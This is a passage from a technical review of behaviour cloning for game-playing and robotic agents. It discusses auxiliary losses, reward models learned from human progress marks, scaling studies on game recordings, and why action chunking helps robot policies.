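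The group also changed how the agent moves. MIA receives a new image 3.75 times a second and responds to each one with eight movement actions, which it carries out before it receives the next image. It therefore moves for about a quarter of a second at a time without new information.

To evaluate the agent, people played the setter live and judged whether it had done what they asked. It succeeded in over 70% of these interactions, which is 75% of the rate that people achieve as solvers. The paper's abstract instead says that the agent succeeds 75% of the time. The first version is very probably right, since the results section gives it and DeepMind's own summary of the work, *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021), repeats it. If so, people succeeded at least 93% of the time.

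The setters were not trying to make the agent fail, and they may even have helped it a little. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that people tend to give easier instructions to less competent agents, so live ratings probably make weak agents look somewhat better than they are and the differences between agents look smaller.

### What the loss and the eight-step control contributed

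In separate ablations, the group removed the contrastive loss and the eight-step control. Both versions did clearly worse than the full agent. The drops appear only as bars in a chart, so the text doesn't show which change mattered more.

Removing a component also changes the size of the network, and larger networks did better in this study. This matters little for the contrastive loss, because removing it only reduced the network from 57 million parameters to 56 million. The version without eight-step control did worse despite being larger, with 66 million parameters.

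Another limitation of the test of eight-step control is that the two versions also differed in how often they observed and acted. The full agent received 3.75 images a second and chose eight actions from each, for 30 actions a second, whereas the version without eight-step control received 15 images a second and chose one action from each. The group offers several possible explanations for the benefit but says that the real one is unclear.

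This study tested a single loss that uses only the recordings, whereas the 2020 study added two losses together. The agent performed worse without it, but we can't tell from this result whether the loss mainly improved recognition or also helped the agent recover from mistakes.

Another ablation suggests that recognition was a bottleneck. The full agent divides each image into 432 regions before combining them with the words of the instruction. When the group used 30 coarser regions instead, the agent did worse.

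### A better network on the old recordings

More data could explain why MIA was better than its predecessors, so the group also trained it on the old Playroom recordings. With the same data, MIA beat the 2020 agent by 20% on average on the scripted tasks, even though that agent was trained by cloning with both auxiliary losses and MIA used only one.

The improvement must therefore have come from the new network, the eight-step control or other details of training. These changes more than made up for any harm from dropping the object-in-view loss. Adding the two auxiliary losses had nearly doubled the success rate in 2020, but some of that gain may have come from compensating for weaknesses in the 2020 network, and a better network might benefit less from them.

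MIA still had a contrastive loss when it beat the older agent, and it got worse in the Playhouse without one, so these results don't show that architecture makes auxiliary losses unnecessary. To separate the effects of these changes, the group would have had to train the new network on the Playroom recordings without the contrastive loss, and the old network with eight-step control, but it reports neither experiment.

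### Overfitted agents that people preferred

To avoid overfitting, developers often stop training when the loss on held-out demonstrations reaches its lowest point. The group tried this with agents of several sizes, trained on different amounts of data. The agents that stopped early always did worse, on the scripted tasks and with people, than those that trained for the full 5 billion steps.

This is probably partly because the held-out loss is a sum of several losses that behave differently. The movement loss showed little or no overfitting, while the language and contrastive losses began to rise quite early. Stopping when the total is lowest may keep the agent's language predictions from getting worse, but end training before its movements have stopped improving.

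A rising language loss also need not mean worse answers. Suppose that half of all people would call a certain chair "blue" and the other half "light blue". An agent that gives each answer a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If more training makes it 95% sure of "blue" and leaves 5% for "light blue", the average loss rises to

$$\frac{-\ln 0.95-\ln 0.05}{2}\approx 1.52$$

The loss has more than doubled, but someone asking about the chair would accept either answer. This example is hypothetical, and the group did not test whether this kind of overconfidence explains its result.

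Held-out loss was also a poor guide to the best network size. Total held-out loss hardly differed among networks with 5, 16, 56 and 121 million parameters, but the larger ones succeeded more often in interactions with people. More data improved both the loss and the success rate.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* measures how well several cheaper tests reproduce the ranking of agents by live human ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.46 for the probability that an agent assigns to people's recorded actions and 0.64 for scripted tasks. The probability score was mainly useful for spotting bad agents, since many of the good ones had nearly identical scores.

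The group's new Standardised Test Suite did better, with a correlation of 0.81. The suite replays a recorded human episode up to a chosen moment, such as just after an instruction, and the agent then takes over. Raters watch a video of the agent's behaviour and mark it as a success or a failure. Each agent attempts each of 160 such scenarios ten times.

Because a person has controlled the solver up to that moment, every attempt starts in a situation that people reach. The suite can reveal drift that begins within an attempt, but not trouble that an agent carries over from earlier tasks, as can happen in a live five-minute episode. The high correlation suggests that this omission did not much affect how these particular agents ranked.

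### Captions for an object that nobody had demonstrated

MIA needed demonstrations to handle a new object, but it learned from them quickly. With fewer than 12 hours of recordings involving a drum, it reached its best performance at lifting drums and naming their colours. *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition* (Yan, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) tested whether written descriptions could replace those demonstrations.

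They first trained a separate network to write captions. People had described only 78,000 of the roughly 2 billion recorded Playhouse frames. To make use of the rest, the network wrote captions for them, and a second network tried to reconstruct each image from its caption alone. The captioning network received more reward when the caption made the image easier to reconstruct and sounded like something a person would write.

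The trained captioning network then supplied targets for two auxiliary losses while the agent trained by cloning. The caption loss trained the agent to produce the caption for its current image. The caption-matching loss, which has the same form as MIA's contrastive loss, trained it to tell whether a caption belonged to an image. The original human-written captions added new information, so these losses are of kind (b), extra labels on situations the demonstrator produced.

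For the test, Yan and colleagues removed all 9,344 episodes with an instruction about a drum, though drums remained visible in the background of 4.4% of the frames. The captioning network received 585 captions that mentioned drums. The resulting agent performed about 70% as well as an agent trained on the missing episodes, while an agent without the caption losses did poorly. With only 150 drum captions instead of 585, the agent did about as well at naming colours and slightly worse at lifting.

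The uncaptioned images were important too. When the captioning network trained on the same 585 drum captions without them, the agent that learned from the network's captions did significantly worse.

This is one of the clearest examples of what an auxiliary loss can do. The agent already knew how to find and lift other objects, and mainly needed to connect the word "drum" with what a drum looks like. Descriptions could supply that connection with far less effort than demonstrations. The losses did not change the agent's performance on objects it already knew, so Yan and colleagues had filled a gap in its knowledge without making it more skilful in general.

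### Marks of progress and regress

DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) explains that the group returned to reinforcement learning because imitation gives every moment the same weight, a problem illustrated earlier by the single decisive grasp. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) present the method in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

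The group first had people give instructions to a cloned agent. In some episodes, a second person watched, took over when the agent was clearly failing, completed the task, and handed control back. Raters later watched recordings of these episodes, and of some episodes between two people, from the solver's point of view. They marked each moment when the solver made progress towards the current goal or moved away from it.

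If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, raters would give a positive mark for each step toward that goal: picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. They would give a negative mark for picking up something else, wandering into another room or typing irrelevant words. Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

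These data contain the agent's own mistakes and a judgement of each one, which the original demonstrations lacked. The takeovers also contain examples of recovery, much like the corrections in DAgger. But the group still cloned only the episodes between two people, so the takeovers influenced the agent only through the reward.

In similar work on language models, raters usually compare two complete answers to the same question. That is difficult in the Playhouse, because two episodes may involve different rooms, requests and conversations. The group therefore compared different moments of the same episode.

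### From marks to a reward

The reward model is a network that gives every moment of an episode a score $U$, which should be higher the closer the solver is to doing what the setter asked. The training software picks two moments, $t_1$ and a later $t_2$. If there are only positive marks between them, the loss is

$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(U(x_{\le t_2})-U(x_{\le t_1})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

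where $x_{\le t}$ stands for all the images and text up to moment $t$. Minimising this loss makes the later score higher than the earlier one. If there are only negative marks between the two moments, the software swaps the two scores in the formula. If there are none, it penalises any change in the score, and if there are marks of both kinds, it skips the pair.

For example, suppose the score rises by 1.5 when the solver picks up the orange duck. Then $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20 if a rater marked this as progress. If the rater marked it as a mistake, the loss is 1.70, and training will push the later score down.

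During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is the change in the score:

$$r_t=U(x_{\le t+1})-U(x_{\le t})$$

The sum of these rewards over an episode is the final score minus the first one, because the intermediate scores cancel. If the agent gains 1.5 by picking up the duck and loses 1.5 by dropping it, the total is zero. Apart from a small effect of discounting later rewards, the agent can't gain anything by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck.

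The reward model started as a copy of the cloned agent and kept the cloning and contrastive losses as auxiliary losses during its training. The group also created artificial failures by giving some episodes the wrong instruction or answer. When they instead trained a network to predict the raters' marks directly and used its predictions as the reward, the agent still improved on cloning, but by much less.

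### What practice added to cloning

The agent practised with setter replay, as in 2020, while continuing to train on the cloning and contrastive losses. It therefore had both auxiliary information (kind (a)) and reward on its own rollouts (kind (d)).

The clearest comparison is on the scripted task of putting one object next to another. Cloning alone stopped improving this skill after about 700,000 network updates. The group then continued training one copy of the agent with cloning alone and another with cloning plus reinforcement learning. The second copy reached about twice the success rate of the first, so additional training by cloning does not explain the gain.

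Even with 165 million parameters, a cloned agent did worse than the 71-million-parameter agent trained with reinforcement learning, both on the scripted tasks and on a harder version of the Standardised Test Suite. Reinforcement learning worked better with larger networks, so using both can help more than using either alone.

With people as live setters, the final agent succeeded 89% of the time and usually finished sooner than the cloned agent. This was 92% of the human success rate according to the main text, or 93% according to one caption and a later passage. In 2021, MIA had reached 75%, so the shortfall relative to people fell from 25% to about 8%. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of this improvement, because the 2022 network was somewhat larger and the two evaluations were separate. But a cloned agent with the new network did significantly worse with people than the final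 agent.

As in the Playroom, instructions that require movement benefited more than questions did. The group again did not measure recovery separately, so the agent may have learned to recover from its own mistakes or to make fewer of them.

The initial cloned agent already had the contrastive loss, which stayed on during reinforcement learning, and the reward model had it too. The results therefore show how much practice can add to an agent that already has an auxiliary loss, but not how well the same practice would work without one. The 5.1 million marks also provided information that the cloned agents never received. The group did not test what cloning could have achieved if people had spent the same time recording more demonstrations.

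### Why scripted rewards did not carry over

Collecting millions of marks is expensive, and the group already had programs that could score six simple tasks. It therefore trained another agent with cloning and reinforcement learning, this time using the programs' scores as the reward. That agent did well on the six tasks but poorly on the test suite, where it had to carry out requests that people made up.

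This is probably because six tasks with fixed wording cover very little of what people ask for. The 162 scenarios in this version of the suite came from episodes in which people had tried to challenge the agent, with requests such as "Form a triangle by using 3 books in the living room". Practice at lifting and counting objects does not teach an agent to arrange them in a triangle. The agent continued to clone human play during training, but this was evidently not enough to preserve the wider range of skills.

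Programs also score valid behaviour incorrectly. To score a lifting task, someone has to decide exactly how high an object must go, and the right height may differ for a duck and a table. For colours, the program accepts only one name. Yan and colleagues found that people scored only 51% when asked the colour of a drum, largely because they typed answers such as "light blue" where the program required "cyan". An agent trained on such scores will learn the program's vocabulary instead of the words people use.

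A learned reward also has weaknesses. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that raters tend to judge the current moment, so agents may avoid steps that look wrong but are necessary later. For example, if someone asks for a book that is under a lamp, the agent has to move the lamp first, but a rater might mark this as picking up the wrong object.

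The reward model is also reliable only for behaviour similar to what the raters saw. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the old ratings don't cover, and the model's scores become less reliable. This is another form of distribution shift. The group's solution resembles DAgger in that they let the new agent act, collect new ratings and train again.

### Repeating the cycle

DeepMind tried this on requests to build towers. It collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, had people mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. It then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent, had people mark those too, and repeated the training on both sets.

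| Solver | Success at building towers (%) |
|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 28 |
| After one round of feedback | 57 |
| After two rounds | 72 |
| People | 61 |

The second round more than doubled the number of marked episodes, so some of its 15-point gain may come from having more data rather than from using the newer agent's episodes. A fair test would have compared the second round with another 66,000 episodes from the original cloned agent.

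The human score of 61% seems low for stacking objects. In an earlier version of the test suite, the group examined 100 episodes in which raters had judged that a person failed. In 25 of them the person had not attempted the task, and in another 41 the problem was with the judging, for example because the rater was strict or the answer was ambiguous. Practised people scored close to 100% on that version. The agent's 72% is therefore higher than the average paid participant's score under these conditions, but probably well below what a careful person could achieve.

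## Video games: whether more data and larger models suffice

Judging an agent's own play takes a lot of human time, but people already record huge amounts of their own video game play. If cloning worked with enough of these recordings, developers could skip both auxiliary losses and practice by the agent.

There is a good case that more data and larger models suffice. The Playroom agents improved with every doubling of the data. In the analysis by Foster and colleagues, a clone's shortfall shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations if the network can represent the expert. Causal confusion, such as copying the last action, should also fade with enough varied data if the policy can observe everything the expert responded to. More recordings may also fix weaknesses that nobody has noticed, whereas auxiliary losses usually target known ones.

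### A toy braking problem

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They collected more than 8,300 hours of human play from over 40 games and trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to predict keyboard and mouse actions 20 times a second. The networks also receive the previous actions, which they can easily copy. Yue and colleagues kept this input because it made the play look more human. For example, it makes the agent keep moving in one direction for a while before it turns.

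They first studied copying in a toy version of de Haan and colleagues' brake-light example. A policy has to decide whether to brake, based on whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random numbers. The expert brakes only for obstacles, which last for several steps. The measure of success is

$$c=\ln p(\text{brake}\mid \text{obstacle, light off})-\ln p(\text{brake}\mid \text{no obstacle, light on})$$

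A policy that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second scores 2.2. A policy that copies the light brakes with probability 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, so it scores −2.2.

Networks with at least one hidden layer learned to respond mainly to the obstacle, and deeper ones learned this faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule can solve the problem.

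The recordings contain the evidence a model needs to learn not to rely on the brake light. When an obstacle appears, the expert brakes while the light is still off, and when it disappears, the expert stops braking while the light is still on. If each obstacle lasts 20 steps, a model that copies the light is wrong only on the first of them and on the step after the obstacle has gone. More training helps because the recordings include these rare steps. The toy problem doesn't cover hidden causes or situations missing from the recordings.

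### How much the large models use the images

In a real game, nobody can list all the correct and misleading cues. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how much a model's predictions depend on the images at all. They replaced some frames of a recording with frames from another scene in the same game, left the recorded actions unchanged, and compared the model's predictions before and after:

$$\text{score}=\sum \mathrm{KL}\big(f(o,a)\,\|\,f(\tilde o,a)\big)$$

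$f$ gives the model's action probabilities, $o$ is the set of original images, $\tilde o$ is the set of altered images, and $a$ is the set of previous actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The sum runs over several points in each recording.

If a model gives "forward" a probability of 0.9 and "stop" 0.1, and both become 0.5 after the swap, the score rises by 0.37. A model that only copies its last action makes the same prediction before and after the swap, so its score does not rise.

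The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, about 30 million frames. This is good evidence that larger models trained on more data depend less on the action history alone. But the score doesn't measure whether a model uses the right part of the image, so a network that relied on a brake light on the screen could also score highly. The score may also rise because a model becomes more confident, since confident predictions can change more. It kept rising even after models had begun to overfit.

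### How well the models play

Held-out error also improved steadily with more data. For the largest model, Yue and colleagues fitted the curve

$$L(D)=1.111+\left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}$$

where $D$ is the number of training frames and $L$ is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, for which 1 would be perfect. The second term is the part that more data can remove. Each doubling of the data reduces it by about 15%, so halving it takes about 19 times as much data.

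Success in the games followed model size less closely. The table gives results, averaged over three runs, in two simple games the researchers built for testing.

| Model | Seconds to complete a lap | Hits scored minus hits taken |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 44 | 28 |
| 600 million, pretrained on extra video | 38 | 24 |
| 1.2 billion | 37 | 37 |

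The largest model did best overall, but performance did not improve steadily with size among the smaller ones. The pretrained model used extra video, about ten times the amount of labelled data, with the players' actions predicted by another network. This pretraining substantially reduced held-out error, but its effect on play was mixed, with faster laps and slightly worse results in the shooting game.

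Yue and colleagues also describe their best model's play as competitive with human play. To compare model sizes, they ran each model three times from nine starting points in four commercial games, including *Doom* and *Quake*, for about 90 seconds at a time. They kept the best of the three runs, which hides unreliable play. Then they watched pairs of videos without knowing which model was which, and judged which looked more human and made more progress. They preferred the largest model. These ratings compare the models only with one another, so they don't establish how well the models play relative to people.

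At one point in *Quake*, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door, but many people press them while turning, so even thousands of hours of recorded play give little sign that the buttons matter. According to Yue and colleagues' project page, the model pressed all three in about 20% of attempts, and in about 80% when instructed to press the red button.

### What the scaling study leaves open

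The study didn't include a model trained with an auxiliary loss, so its results show that scale helps but not that it makes other objectives unnecessary. A contrastive or future-prediction loss might still have improved performance at 1.2 billion parameters, or let a smaller model do as well.

The training data also included corrections. A person watched an early model play, took over when it got stuck, and guided it back to a normal situation. Yue and colleagues trained on the person's actions during these takeovers, much as in DAgger. The corrections made up less than 1% of the 8,300 hours of data, but that could still amount to almost 83 hours of situations that ordinary recordings lack. Yue and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained without the corrections, so the agent's ability to recover may come more from these hours than from the rest of the data.

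Some of the gap between prediction and play came from small differences between the training images and the live ones. The training videos had been compressed, while the live images had not, and the programs for training and play resized images slightly differently. People could not see the difference, but it changed the model's predictions. More recordings made in the same way would not have revealed the problem. Randomly altering the training images and resizing both sets the same way reduced it.

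### NitroGen: 40,000 hours from the internet

NVIDIA's *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) has nearly five times as much data, with 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. The data comes from videos in which the player displays a picture of the controller on the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. A network read the actions from this picture.

Even when trained on all 71,000 hours of raw video, the model predicted "do nothing" too often. The researchers therefore kept only segments in which the player was doing something at least half of the time. Cowling used a similar remedy for his motionless robot arm.

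NitroGen has no auxiliary loss. It sees one image and predicts a block of 16 actions by refining noise. In training, the software mixes a recorded block $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the difference between them:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\pi_\theta(a_\tau,o,\tau)-(a-\epsilon)\big\|^2,\qquad a_\tau=(1-\tau)\,\epsilon+\tau a$$

Here $o$ is the image, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded block). In play, the refinement takes 16 steps.

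Magne and colleagues tested transfer by leaving one game out of NitroGen's training data, then training it further on a limited number of recordings from that game. They compared it with a network of the same design trained only on those recordings with the same amount of compute. Across different amounts of data, the pretrained network's completion rate averaged 10% higher in one game and 25% higher in another. With 30 hours of recordings from the second game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game.

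These gains are relative, so a 52% gain would raise a 40% success rate to about 61%. The gains show that general skills carry over, but an agent still has to learn a new game's rules from recordings of that game.

NitroGen is far from being able to finish games. Its test tasks usually last a few minutes, and it can't follow instructions or plan far ahead. Magne and colleagues present it as a base for further training, including reinforcement learning.

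### Quake with a small network

In *Cortex*, Malyshau (2026) tested how far a small specialist could get by training a policy with 11 million parameters on the 475 hours of *Quake* in Yue and colleagues' public data. The policy receives its visual features from a larger, frozen network pretrained on other images. Once the features had been computed, training took 3.3 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

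In 40 two-minute attempts at the first level, the policy always got through the opening door and down past a gate, and killed at least one enemy in 38. But it never finished the level, and died in 33 attempts. Recordings from a single game and general visual features are evidently enough to play the opening competently, but not to finish a level.

Malyshau ran Yue and colleagues' smallest model and NitroGen in the same setup. Neither finished the level in five attempts, and both usually got stuck near the start. This suggests that thousands of hours of data from other games are a poor substitute for practicing the task itself or having good recordings of it. It doesn't show that small specialist models are better in general, because Malyshau didn't test Yue and colleagues' largest model, and NitroGen needed an improvised controller-to-keyboard conversion that had no jump button.

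The policy often got stuck looking at a nearby wall or at water. The recordings include similar frames in which people turn away, but not always in the same direction. Malyshau tried giving more weight to frames that resembled the policy's failures, similar to the reweighting Spencer and colleagues proposed. Deaths fell from 15 to 10 in 20 attempts, but the policy fought less and got past the gate slightly less often. Longer training and a longer visual history improved held-out accuracy without clearly improving play. Malyshau proposes human corrections as the next step.

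### Minecraft: cloning as a base for reinforcement learning

OpenAI tried cloning on a very large scale in *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse inputs. From about 2,000 hours of these recordings, a network learned to infer a player's actions from the frames before and after them. It then labelled 70,000 hours of internet video with actions for use in cloning.

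The cloned model learned to cut down trees and occasionally to build a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It built an average of 0.19 tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for experienced players. Further cloning on ten-minute recordings of people building a house raised its rate of building tables 213-fold, and the model began to make stone tools. The choice of recordings therefore mattered as well as their number.

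Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The agent had ten minutes and earned a reward for each item it obtained along the way.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Furthest progress |
|---|---|
| None | Almost no reward; never learned to collect logs reliably |
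| Cloning on all videos | Mined iron ore and built furnaces, but did not smelt iron |
| The same, then cloning on videos of early play | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

People given the same task got the pickaxe in 12% of episodes. But the agent got an iron pickaxe over 80% of the time, compared with 57% for people.

The agent needed both cloning and practice here. Collecting one log takes about 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacked at random half of the time would manage this about once in $10^{18}$ tries, so it would almost never earn the reward it needs to learn from. Cloning made early successes common enough to reinforce. With practice, the agent then made items that the clone never made by itself, using a model half the size of the largest clone.

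Reinforcement learning also needed an extra loss that penalised the agent for moving too far from the clone's action probabilities. Without it, the agent stopped progressing after about 100,000 episodes, probably because it had forgotten later skills, such as making a pickaxe, while still learning to chop wood. This loss preserved skills learned through cloning, so it served a different purpose from the perception losses in the Playroom.

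### SIMA 2: imitation on top of a general model

In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a model already trained on text and images. They trained it on human play in seven commercial games and three research environments, mixed with ordinary Gemini training data. They also had a larger Gemini model add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

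SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to experienced players who had the same time limits. It still lagged in combat and in gathering resources. In *Minecraft*, which was not among its training games, it completed 26 of 50 types of task, compared with two for SIMA 1. SIMA 2 has a new base model, more data, added reasoning and reinforcement learning, so these comparisons can't show how much imitation or scale contributed. The main results compare the agent before and after reinforcement learning only on tests of coding, mathematics and science, not on gameplay.

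The comparison with models not trained on game actions is more informative. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. The team concluded that pretraining on text and images does not produce the ability to act.

That conclusion quickly became outdated. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Game Generation to Game Playing* that Gemini 4 Argon, a general commercial model, completed 82.7% of the tasks in a *Minecraft* benchmark, while the best policy trained specifically for games completed 69.6%. The tasks differ from the SIMA team's, so the two teams' scores aren't directly comparable, but general models can now clearly play some games well. This is probably the best current evidence for scale, although it concerns general training much more than cloning game recordings.

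SIMA 2 also practised in *ASKA*, a game about Viking survival, without any human demonstrations from it. One Gemini model suggested tasks and another scored the attempts. The agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds of training on its own attempts, it succeeded at all of them. The model that scored the training attempts also scored this evaluation, so the results may overstate the agent's ability. But in a separate test, with a person giving the instructions, an agent trained in this way got much further in the game than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

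### Continued pretraining and scripted players in late 2026

Developers now often continue pretraining a general model on recordings from many games. GameScaling, released in October 2026, was trained this way on 1,600 hours of human play, covering 80 games according to *Game2Player* (2026). Liu, Wu and colleagues compared it with other models on five games from a benchmark that pauses the game while a model computes. Their own model, Script2Play, learned by behavior cloning from programs that a coding agent wrote to play games.

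| Model | Game recordings used in training | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues' released model | 8,300 hours, human | 0.037 |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours, human | 0.064 |
| GameScaling, 0.8 billion parameters | 1,600 hours, human | 0.168 |
| GameScaling, 2 billion | 1,600 hours, human | 0.135 |
| GameScaling, 9 billion | 1,600 hours, human | 0.361 |
| Script2Play, 4 billion | 150 hours, scripted | 0.640 |

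None of the benchmark's games were in Script2Play's training data. The largest of the three GameScaling models did best, but the model with 2 billion parameters did no better than the one with 0.8 billion, and the margins of error are wide. The number of hours of training data did not predict success well. On the three games with a score for random play, Yue and colleagues' model did about as well as that score, and NitroGen did only slightly better. Neither model had been trained to follow this benchmark's instructions, and the models differ in many other ways.

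A more controlled test trained the same network in the same way on either 8.7 hours of human play or 8.7 hours of scripted play, covering the same *Minecraft* tasks. On tasks left out of training, the network trained on scripted play led by 10 to 18 percentage points throughout. From the second pass through the data, it also beat a network trained on 40 hours of human play. Scripted players don't wander or get distracted, and all their recordings end in success.

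Extra data can make a policy worse. A policy trained only to dodge and survive scored 0.74 in a survival game. When Liu, Wu and colleagues added recordings of running and jumping, the score dropped to 0.43 because the policy kept moving forward and fell. Adding combat recordings caused no such drop.

### Long tasks, recovery and the missing comparison

The evidence that scale helps is strongest for the problems of copied actions and unfamiliar scenery. NitroGen did about as well in newly generated levels as in fixed ones it might have seen in training. SIMA 2 could navigate photorealistic worlds after training only in games and simulators, probably helped by Gemini's earlier training on images.

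*HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) notes that policies trained on many games often lose precision and reliability over long periods. Limited memory is part of the reason. Script2Play sees only the current frame, so it can't remember which rooms it has already searched for ammunition, and training on more recordings wouldn't change that. SIMA 2 has a short memory too, because a longer one would slow its reactions.

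None of these studies measured how recovery changes with scale. A useful experiment would be to train the same network on increasing amounts of play, with and without corrections, then place each trained network facing a wall and count how often it gets away. Adding a version with an auxiliary loss for each amount of data would also answer the question that Yue and colleagues left open.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a *Minecraft* agent that first learns to predict how the game will unfold. Cloning worked better with features from this prediction network than with features from a general model or with training from scratch. Practice inside the predicted game improved the agent further, and it obtained diamonds without practising in the real one. It also clearly outperformed OpenAI's cloned agent with a hundredth of the data, which suggests that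 what a network learns to predict can matter more than how many hours of data it is trained on.

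## Robots that act in blocks: a test of whether drift causes the failures

Most cloned robot policies choose a block of consecutive actions from one observation and carry out several of them, sometimes for half a second or more, before using a new image. The Playhouse agent's eight-step control worked the same way. A robot that acts like this can't react at once when a cup starts to slip. Developers accept this delay because policies that choose one action at a time often do much worse, even in simulators that wait while the network computes.

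The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. A 400-step task takes 400 decisions if the robot chooses one action at a time, but only 50 if it chooses them in blocks of eight. If each decision has a 1% chance of sending the robot off course, the chance of at least one such error falls from 98% to 39%.

But this assumes that choosing eight actions correctly is no harder than choosing one. If every action in a block has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the task is 98% with or without blocks. Blocks then help only if an error does less damage when the policy doesn't react to it immediately.

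### When blocks or added noise stop exponential growth

That can happen in a stable system. Simchowitz and colleagues proved their exponential lower bound for simple policies that respond to the current situation, whereas a policy partway through a block is still responding to an earlier situation. In a simulation of one of their hard cases, policies that acted in blocks of four or eight strayed less than a similar policy that chose one action at a time.

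Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that, under certain conditions, the error over a whole rollout is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The physical system must be stable without any feedback, and the blocks must be long enough. The planned actions must also be able to settle the system if it behaves as the policy predicts, though the prediction need not be correct.

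The earlier toy example with two worlds shows why. An agent that uses world A's rule in world B turns a drift of $x$ into $1.5x$ at every step. Suppose it plans two corrections at a time, still expecting world A. Its first correction is $-x$, after which it expects a drift of $-0.5x$, so its second is $0.5x$. In world B the drift actually goes

$$x \;\to\; 0.5x + x = 1.5x \;\to\; 0.75x - 0.5x = 0.25x$$

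The drift still grows at first, but by the end of the block it has shrunk to a quarter of its starting size, because the system reduces the error while the agent isn't making it worse. After ten steps, a drift of 0.01 has shrunk to about 0.00001, whereas it grows to 0.58 for the agent that corrects itself at every step.

Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy only sets a target position, and a fast built-in controller moves the arm there. Zhang and colleagues tested blocks on Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. The policies received exact positions instead of images, and they learned from another network that always acted the same way in the same situation. Carrying out slightly longer blocks still raised success sharply, so poor vision and human pauses can't be the only reasons blocks help. Blocks severely hurt performance on a simulated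 running figure, which isn't stable without feedback.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. Software adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands during the task but records the commands the expert intended. Because the expert has to correct the effects, the recordings contain recoveries. The disturbances push the system furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most examples.

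With half of the runs disturbed and half clean, the rollout error is at most proportional to the task's length times the error on these recordings. The proof requires smooth dynamics and policies, and an expert that recovers from small disturbances. On the running figure, this method did about as well as DAgger without running the learned policy to collect data. Recording the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones ruined performance.

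### Do errors really die away?

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) checked the stability condition in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal slightly changed one action, let the robot carry out its remaining actions without looking again, and measured the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs over 24 steps. He called a situation stable if the gap clearly shrank by at least half, and unstable if it clearly at least doubled.

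Only 0% to 5.5% of situations were stable, depending on the task and their source, and 3% to 31% were unstable. In the rest, the gap changed by less than a factor of two or the measurement was too uncertain to classify them. Letting the policy choose again at every step rarely made the gap shrink either.

Most of the growth came in the first few steps, after which it levelled off. In demonstrations of a lifting task, 70% of situations counted as unstable over 8 steps but only 21% over 24. This is milder than exponential growth, but the guarantee for blocks assumes steady decay. The theory therefore shows how blocks could limit drift, but not that this is their main benefit on real tasks.

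### The August 2026 test

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, proposed a different explanation. People rely on memory when they demonstrate a task, but most robot policies receive only the latest one or two frames. If a person pauses for ten frames to line up a part, a policy that receives two frames has no record of how long it has been waiting, so it may move too early or never move. A policy that carries out a long block of actions can reproduce the whole pause, or at least make fewer decisions during it.

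To test this, they trained policies that always saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, varying only how many of the 15 the robot carried out before looking again. The four simulated tasks were screwing a leg into a table top, pushing a T-shaped block into position, fitting a gear onto a shaft, and completing four kitchen chores. For each task, they compared human demonstrations with demonstrations from a memoryless program or network that acted only on information the policy also received.

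With human demonstrations, success was highest for blocks of intermediate length in all four tasks. With memoryless demonstrators, carrying out one action at a time worked best or nearly best, and longer blocks generally did worse.

People and programs differ in more than memory, so the most informative comparison is between two programs on the table-leg task. One was memoryless, and the other was the same program with hidden behaviors added, including waits of up to 16 steps and up to three extra rounds of lining up the leg. These additions were enough to make blocks of intermediate length work best again.

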